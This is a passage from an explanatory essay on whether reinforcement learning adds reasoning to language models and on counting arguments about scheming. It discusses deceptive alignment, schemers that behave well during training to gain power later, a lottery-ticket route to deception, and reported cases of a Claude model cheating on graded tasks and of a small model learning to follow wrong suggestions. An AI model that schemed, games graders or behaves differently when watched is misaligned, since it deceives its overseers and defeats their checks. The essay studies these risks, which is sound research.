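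Two reasonable criteria can also disagree about the same model. Gröger and colleagues fine-tuned early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of them and the shift adapter with only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter managed 38 to 41. By the constant-shift criterion the capacity formed between those two points, but by the criterion of easy fine-tuning it was there from the first. (The scoring checked which script the model used, not whether the text made sense.)

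At the same checkpoints, accuracy on ordinary tasks after fine-tuning depended heavily on pretraining. At 9 billion tokens, a shift already raised accuracy on three text-classification tasks from 57% to 86%. On science questions, neither a shift nor LoRA did appreciably better than always giving the most common answer, even at 105 billion tokens, but both reached about 85% in the finished base model. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from what the model learned in later pretraining.

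## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning abilities to language models

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection than any other stage of training. A language model generates several answers to the same question, and the feedback only scores those answers. These answers play the role of the variants that researchers made by adding noise in the random perturbation experiments. If none of the answers is right, training has no correct answer to make more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this limits a model to what it could already do.

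### Amplifying the answers that score well

Models that work through mathematics or programming problems step by step usually learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program called a verifier gives an answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise the average reward

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

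where $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives answer $y$ to problem $x$. The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample several answers to each problem, often eight.
2. Score them with the verifier.
3. Change the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
4. Sample again from the changed model.

For a single problem, an idealised version of step 3 is

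$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, e^{\eta r(y')}}$$

When $\eta$ is small, the change in $p(y)$ is about $\eta\, p(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. This is the replicator equation again, with whole answers as the competing types and reward as their fitness. With $\eta = \ln 2$, each round doubles the odds of the right answer. These are its probabilities for three different starting values:

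| Rounds | Starts at 0.01 | Starts at 0.001 | Starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 51% | 0% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 97% | 0% |

An answer with probability zero never appears, so it never receives a reward and its probability stays at zero. A language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so the practical limit is how often the right answer appears. In groups of eight samples, an answer with probability 0.01 appears in about one group in 13, and an answer with probability 0.000001 in about one in 125,000. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so a group of eight wrong answers contributes nothing to training.

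Real updates can also favour common answers more strongly than the table suggests. In the table, the answer that starts at a probability of 0.001 needs ten rounds to pass one half, and the one that starts at 0.01 needs seven. If the updates instead follow the gradient of the average reward with respect to the right answer's logit, with a single wrong alternative, the rarer answer takes about nine times as long. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of behaviour "rich-get-richer dynamics".

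### Base models catch up with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The trained models were better at $k = 1$, but the base models improved faster as $k$ grew and overtook them at values of $k$ in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$.

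The same thing happened within a single training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped only slightly. Raising the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's did not close the gap, so the trained model's less varied answers do not explain the whole difference.

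Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning in the trained models already existed in the base models. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, almost everything the trained model could solve was also within reach of the base model. (In the programming and picture experiments, the starting models had already had some post-training, so those results are about what RLVR adds to that, and not to pretraining alone.)

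Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. It supplies much more information per problem than right-or-wrong verdicts do. Each verdict carries at most one bit, while a 5,000-token solution carries 500 bits if its tokens average just 0.1 bits of information for the student model.

### What pass@k can measure

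If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for why the pass@k curves of base and trained models cross: the trained model solves some problems almost every time but loses the ability to solve others.

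If one of 256 samples from the base model reaches the correct answer through sound reasoning, that is good evidence that the solution was available before reinforcement learning. Picking one sample out of 256 takes 8 bits, far too few to describe a page of mathematics. So the base model had the solution, by the test of presence used earlier for neurons and subnetworks.

The reasoning behind a correct answer is not always sound, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's reasoning on the problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous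 case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but lucky guesses can't explain much of the GSM8K result. Guessing is even less of a problem for programs, which have to pass every test.

Failure at a given $k$ is harder to interpret. If a model fails all 128 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They defend values such as 128 and 1,024 as practical numbers of attempts, which is reasonable, but it makes "what the base model can do" depend partly on how many attempts are allowed.

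Yue and colleagues also used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But an average can hide a rare and decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million instead of one, the solution becomes a million times less likely, but its perplexity rises by only 1.4%. The result therefore makes it plausible that the trained model used reasoning familiar to the base model, but doesn't establish that the base model would have combined that reasoning into the same solution.

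### Better answers from an unchanged model

If the base model can already produce the right answers, better sampling should find some of them without further training, and voting does. On Countdown, Dufour and colleagues' unmodified OLMo model did better with a vote over 50 answers than Gan and Isola's PPO and GRPO models did with the same kind of vote. The results come from different experiments, but it is hard to see what reinforcement learning contributed on this task beyond making a single answer more reliable.

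Voting works only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.01 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, voting would discard the right answer, whereas a verifier would reward it. Reinforcement learning can therefore use knowledge that voting cannot. This is presumably the case for most of the problems that a model solves only at large k in pass@k tests.

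The weight changes also seem simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one rank-1 part of the change recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, across eight models and seven algorithms. That fits the view of Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), who describe reinforcement learning in *Echo Chamber* as amplifying behaviours learned in pretraining. But a low rank alone doesn't rule out new content, because a rank-1 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns still has about 8,000 adjustable numbers, and a model has many such matrices.

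### Small gains that make long chains possible

Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion weights, using the training runs available in early 2025. They left open whether much more training would let the trained models overtake the base ones at large $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of problems, can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base. The sequence could matter because if the right answer to a hard problem has probability $10^{-9}$, training on that problem alone will almost never reward it. If practice on easier problems first raises that probability to $10^{-2}$, ordinary training can reward the answer often enough to raise it further.

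The strongest argument for new abilities that I know of is arithmetical. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of getting the whole chain right is $p^{10}$:

$$0.5^{10} \approx \frac{1}{1024}, \qquad 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the problem about once in 1,000 tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in three. Making each step 1.8 times as reliable therefore makes the model 357 times as likely to solve the whole problem.

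Wang and colleagues tested this with four artificial algebras that the models were unlikely to have met in pretraining. One imitates a cipher machine with three wheels, where combining the settings A, C, Z and B, B, C gives B, D, B. Each wheel moves forward by the number its letter in the second setting stands for (A is 0, B is 1, and so on), wrapping around after Z. They trained the models on only single operations, for 100 steps of GRPO, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

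The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on whole chains, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. As they improved, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had been good at, while the Qwen models largely did not.

How new these abilities are again depends on $k$. In Wang and colleagues' example, the probability of success on each of five steps rises from 0.3 to 0.7, which raises the success rate of the whole chain from 0.24% to 17%. At 0.24%, a model has a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row, so it would usually count as incapable. Given 1,000 attempts, it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, and Yue and colleagues would count the problem as solvable. To that extent, the two papers describe the same kind of change with different cut-offs.

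For longer chains, no practical number of samples $k$ is enough to find a correct answer. With 100 steps and a 0.5 chance of getting each one right, the chance of success is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. With a 0.99 chance per step, it is 37%.

### Knowing how to combine the steps

In these algebra problems the expression itself lists the operations to carry out. Many problems require the solver to work out which skills to use and in what order. A more general formula would be

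$$P(\text{solved}) = q\, p^n$$

where $q$ is the chance that the model sets up the right sequence of $n$ steps. If $q$ is close to zero, making the steps more reliable achieves nothing.

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning can raise $q$ is mixed. In 2025 Yuan and colleagues reported that it can teach a model to compose skills it already has, so that a model that can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ learns to compute $f(g(x))$. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit in a similar setting, using problems that chain calculations in a finite field, a number system that wraps around. Reinforcement learning extended composition to chains of three to five parts, but only if the earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, training on the longer chains brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The paper describes this result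 as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

*OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills frequently scored above 69% on those skills, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required two of them together. On problems that required a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Training on the combinations themselves works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to the first is needed for the second, and trains on the pairs. These are the accuracies on chains of three problems, averaged over eight samples, compared with reinforcement learning on the original problems:

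| Model size | Original problems | Pairs of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models had not trained on chains of three, so something they learned about chaining carried over. But models trained only on the original problems already solved many of the three-problem chains, and average accuracy doesn't show whether there were any they couldn't solve. Similarly, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combinations.

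Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of models' solutions as well as their correctness. They represented each Countdown solution as a tree. For example, $(a + b) \times (c - d)$ is balanced, with two numbers on each branch, while $a - (b \times (c + d))$ is right-heavy, with three of its four numbers on the right. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes that were absent from training, so they were reusing parts in new arrangements. Some arrangements were much easier to learn than others. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and right-heavy trees remained fragile.

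These experiments suggest that the difficulty lies more in getting the first few successful combinations than in the number of steps. This reading fits *Select and Improve* and *Composition-RL* well, since models in both papers could handle longer chains after practising two-part ones.

### Traits that spread along with the reward

An answer has many properties besides being right or wrong, such as its length, its tone and whether it agrees with the user. When its probability rises, all of these become more common with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for the same purpose. Let $s$ score how strongly an answer shows some trait, let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's answers, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. If the score of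 a given answer is fixed, then

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones contain an apology, which makes the overall rate 20%. If an update raises the share of right answers to 80% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to $0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 26\%$, although nobody rewarded apologising. A trait that appears in none of the answers has no covariance with anything, so it cannot spread.

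Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D", and was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, and the covariance closely tracked the change. Unlike the apologies in the example, this habit was useful in training, because with four options a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be right as a random guess.

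Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to identify which pressures favour unwanted traits, so that developers can change those pressures and not only the traits they produce.

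The variety of the training tasks is one possible influence. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, more diverse training can make reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward, dominate even if it is very rare at first. This could happen because a strategy that works on many kinds of task is reinforced by all of them. If each rewarded use of a strategy doubles its odds, and training gives 20 such rewards spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the odds of a habit that works on only one kind rise by a factor of 4, while the odds of a strategy that works on all ten rise by a factor of about a million, provided the model recognises it as the same strategy each time.

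How far a trait spreads depends on which situations the model treats as the same. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, rewarded traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic scenarios, and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data. Cheating spread less widely in an Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged it to cheat. It went on to cheat on other graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model when nothing suggested grading. The bad behaviour appeared in those situations too when a prompt announced that a grader was watching.

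### When selection changes what comes next

In the table of doubling odds, selection only redistributes probability among fixed answers. But a network's answers all depend on the same weights, so rewarding one also changes the probability of answers that nobody sampled. Wang and colleagues' algebra models improved at chains without being rewarded for one, which a pure filter on sampled answers could not have achieved.

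The Price equation can't show whether such a change is selection, because it follows from the definition of an average and holds for any update in which the new model gives zero probability to every answer that had zero probability under the old one. Language models always meet this condition. By that standard, even distillation from a stronger model would count as selection, since the student already gave each of the teacher's solutions some probability, however small.

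The test of presence is a better guide. If each step has a 0.5 probability of success, selecting a correct ten-step solution from the base model's answers takes about 10 bits, so it seems right to say that training selected a solution the model already had. For the 100-step chain, it takes about 100 bits, and no feasible amount of sampling would have found a correct solution. In that case, reinforcement learning selected better ways of doing each step, and the complete solution was new, like the antibodies that appear late in an infection.

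The feedback could also supply a good deal of content. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems per update. That gives 1,024 verdicts of at most one bit each, so 100 updates could provide up to about 100,000 bits, compared with about 400 for the random weight perturbations. The true figure is lower because many verdicts are predictable, but the limit here does not rule out that the feedback taught the model something substantial.

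A version of the substitution test could measure how much the repetition matters. One model would train on only the correct answers from a set sampled entirely from the frozen base model. A second would train with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same total number of samples but drawing them from the model as it changed. Any problems that only the second model could solve, even with thousands of attempts, would be due to selection building on its own earlier results.

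## Counting arguments about the goals that training produces

Reinforcement learning rewards what a model does, whatever its reason for doing it. A model might solve a user's problem because it wants to help, because it wants the reward, or because behaving well now will let it gain power and pursue some other aim later. AI safety researchers call this last case scheming, or deceptive alignment. One of the main reasons they give for expecting it is that training selects from all the possible models that do well in training, and most of those are schemers.

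### More ways to scheme than to be honest

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates the idea with three people who all follow the Bible to the letter. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it turns out to require, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. God could not tell them apart by their conduct. But there is essentially only one way to share all of God's values, a few ways to be a Luther, and many ways to be a Pascal, who can care about anything as long as he wants to stay out of hell.

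Carlsmith sets out the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), using the example of a model whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins. With its assumptions written out, it goes like this:

1. A schemer behaves like an honest model throughout training, so the training data cannot separate the two.
2. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting gold coins, getting something that nearly always comes with them, or getting the reward itself.
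3. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training protects that goal and helps the model gain the power to pursue it.
4. So most of the models that earn high reward are schemers.
5. Training picks among these models roughly in proportion to their number.
6. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because he sees no good justification for step 5. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and Bob ate out last night, that ratio is only weak evidence about where he went, since he may prefer Mexican food.

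Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves to be taken seriously unless there is a specific reason why training would avoid it. A model might also behave well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get a raise, but Carlsmith takes that possibility less seriously because so few goals lead to it. He admits that the hazy version is informal and unprincipled, but says it is the one that influences his view.

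*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Most of the dispute is about whether the known biases of training provide such a reason.

### The same count for overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can give any outputs on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

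Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

A function drawn uniformly from this set would typically solve about one new problem in 20,000. Real networks do far better, even though networks that generalize badly also exist. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that fitted nearly all their training data but scored below 53% on new images, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers trained with ordinary SGD reached 98.5%.

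Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if the two possible outcomes of a coin toss are "lands on its edge" and "does not land on its edge", the principle gives the edge an absurd 50% chance. They also reject the hazy version of the argument, because a similarly hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as plausible. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

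### Counting weight settings

The parody counts functions, but Hubinger replied that one must count programs or weight settings instead, and that simple functions correspond to far more of these than complicated ones. The parody fails under that measure, because most weight settings that fit the data generalise, given a small enough teacher network and enough examples. So Belrose and Pope refute counting every function equally, but not counting by volume in weight space. Whether a calculation that uses the actual distribution of initial weights should still be called "counting" is a question of terminology.

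Nobody knows what share of this volume belongs to schemers. Hubinger himself said researchers don't understand weight space well enough to run the count effectively. Even with an exact figure, researchers could predict the result of training only roughly, since gradient descent often found more accurate networks than random sampling did in the image experiments.

Generalisation does not settle the question either. Researchers can detect overfitting with held-out examples, but a competent schemer would pass such a test. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith made the related point that the absence of overfitting shows that SGD prefers some kinds of model to others. This counts against scheming only if one can name a property that SGD prefers and schemers lack. Behaving similarly on training and test data is not such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

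Simplicity is the most obvious inductive bias to consider, and Hubinger thinks it favours schemers. Suppose all the possible models have the same world knowledge and planning ability, and differ only in their goals. An honest model's goal has to capture what its developers want, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal.

Carlsmith says that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means, and he suspects that schemers gain only a small advantage from having simpler goals. As a rough calculation, if a model's knowledge includes a million concepts, and one of them is "what the developers want", then pointing to that concept takes about 20 bits, so a schemer can save at most about 20 bits by having a simpler goal. But if each extra bit halves a model's probability, saving 20 bits makes the model about a million times more likely,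 so even a small saving would matter unless something offsets it.

A bias towards less computation might offset the argument for schemers. A schemer has to keep working out that good behaviour serves its real goal, which takes computation that an honest model does not need. Hubinger agrees that this counts against schemers but doubts that it matters much. In one set of experiments with translation models, the smallest models that could fit their training data did worst on new data, and he infers that a strong preference for little computation generalises badly. However, a model with few weights also has a short description, so this result doesn't clearly separate the effect of speed from that of simplicity.

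Carlsmith also points out that an enormous ratio may be easy to overcome. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can cut the candidates in half, 100 steps are enough to overcome the ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. However many steps there are, this works only if training favours the non-schemers, for example because scheming uses up computation that could have improved performance.

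Hubinger describes the problem as being some number of bits "underwater". If developers need to add only 10 bits of pressure against deception, a factor of about 1,000, fairly simple measures might be enough. If they need 10,000 bits, they may have to change the training process fundamentally. He thinks it is unclear which is closer to the truth.

### Are there goals to count?

The counting argument also treats a goal as a separate part of the model that one could swap for another without changing the rest. Belrose and Pope think networks instead learn many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. A general-purpose planner with a replaceable goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep knowledge that is useful only for goals it does not have.

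Even an explicit objective inside a system need not become the goal of the whole system. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. As $N$ grows, they expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They do not expect it to plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

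Carlsmith answered that people do book flights to New York because they want to go to New York. If AI systems plan towards explicit goals in the way people do, it will be reasonable to ask which goals they have. The argument therefore depends on AI systems planning this way. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton lists four properties that a model would need for deceptive alignment, starting with goal-directed behaviour, and concludes that the combination is very unlikely under the usual training methods.

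Experiments provide some evidence about which goals training favours. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that this result is hard to explain by simple counting, because a vast number of strange goals would also have fitted the modified levels, yet the network seems to have learned the simple one. Steven Byrnes points out in the same discussion that scheming was far beyond this network's abilities. A network that understood its training could have any goal and still collect the coin, so the training levels would no longer narrow down its goals. The coin experiment is therefore good evidence that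 simplicity affects which goals a network learns, but it provides almost no evidence about whether training produces schemers.

### An unwanted subnetwork at initialisation

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski used lottery tickets to raise a version of the problem. Suppose developers train a network on harmless data. In principle, someone could design a second training procedure that teaches the same initial network to behave identically on those data and badly elsewhere. If the second procedure works by finding a lottery ticket, that ticket is in the network from the start. The developers' training would not select against it, because it does just as well on the harmless data as a ticket that behaves well everywhere.

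Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers that show such a second procedure is possible, at least for images. If Demski is right, a model might contain something deceptive before training begins, which would undermine any safety method that only keeps an honest model honest.

The concern depends on the conjecture that SGD finds and trains a winning ticket, and the evidence for that conjecture is weak. Even if it is true, harmless tickets could outnumber deceptive ones and so determine what the network does. The ticket might also be harmless at first and become deceptive only because of the second procedure.

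The last objection seems the strongest for a network with random weights. Such a network contains no information about its developers or its training, so no part of it can already be planning to deceive them. Deleting the right connections could produce a deceptive subnetwork, but the missing information would have to come from the choice of which connections to delete, and nothing in harmless data would favor that choice.

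Post-training is different because it starts from pretrained weights. The pretraining text includes descriptions of machine learning and many stories about deceit, so a language model may already be able to represent a schemer quite well. A little feedback could then be enough to bring out scheming. Hubinger has said he worries most about deceptive alignment arising after pretraining, and that he thinks it unlikely in models trained only to predict text.

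### High and low path dependence

Step 5 of the counting argument ignores the path training takes. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, ask when this is reasonable. If path dependence is low, similar training runs end with much the same model, so a fixed criterion such as simplicity can predict the result. If it is high, what the network learns early persists and affects what it learns later, so predicting the result requires reasoning about the order of events in training.

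Hubinger makes a separate argument for scheming when path dependence is high. A network first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right", and later comes to understand its own training process. Gradient descent could then use this understanding by making the substitutes exact or replacing them with a reference to what the developers want, but both would take many small corrections. It could also turn the substitutes into long-term goals, and the model would then work out for itself that it should behave as the developers want. Hubinger thinks this last option is the shortest path to high performance. Afterwards, almost any long-term goal would earn the same reward, so the reward would no longer push the model's goal in any direction.

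This argument requires the path to scheming to be shorter or steeper than the paths to the alternatives, whether or not most goals are schemer-like. Nobody has measured these paths in a capable model.

The seed studies give mixed evidence about path dependence. Copies of BERT differed greatly in how they treated word order, while the pretraining of small language models proceeded similarly with every seed. Hebbar and Hubinger take no firm position and list eight properties that might vary separately. For example, consistency between seeds does not guarantee that a result is hard to change. Producing an outcome that random initialisation would give once in $10^{15}$ runs takes about 50 bits of pressure, which a brief change to the training procedure could supply.

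The difference matters for safety testing. If path dependence is high, developers could check a model's motives halfway through training, while it is still too simple to hide them, and expect the result to hold for the finished model. They could also influence those motives by intervening early. But a lab that copied another lab's method with small changes might get a model with different motives. If path dependence is low, labs should get consistent results, but a late reorganisation of the network could make an early check worthless.

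### Does training select for reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is better understood as something that changes the network than as the thing a trained model will want. If developers reward a robot for picking up trash, each reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot need not want reward or even have a concept of it.

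This is also a problem for the counting argument, which treats training as a choice among finished models with high reward. On Turner's account, the relevant candidates are the motives already affecting behaviour when rewards arrive, and most of the goals in the count never affect behaviour. However, a scheming motive that did start to produce good behaviour would be reinforced like any other. The objection therefore suggests that scheming is less likely to arise, but does not show that training would remove it.

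*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are algorithms that learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Language models do not normally learn this way, but they can still become sensitive to how developers score them. For example, the version of Claude that learned to cheat in Qi and colleagues' experiment misbehaved mainly when something suggested it was being graded. That looks more like an interest in reward than scheming, because a schemer would have reason to behave well in front of a grader.
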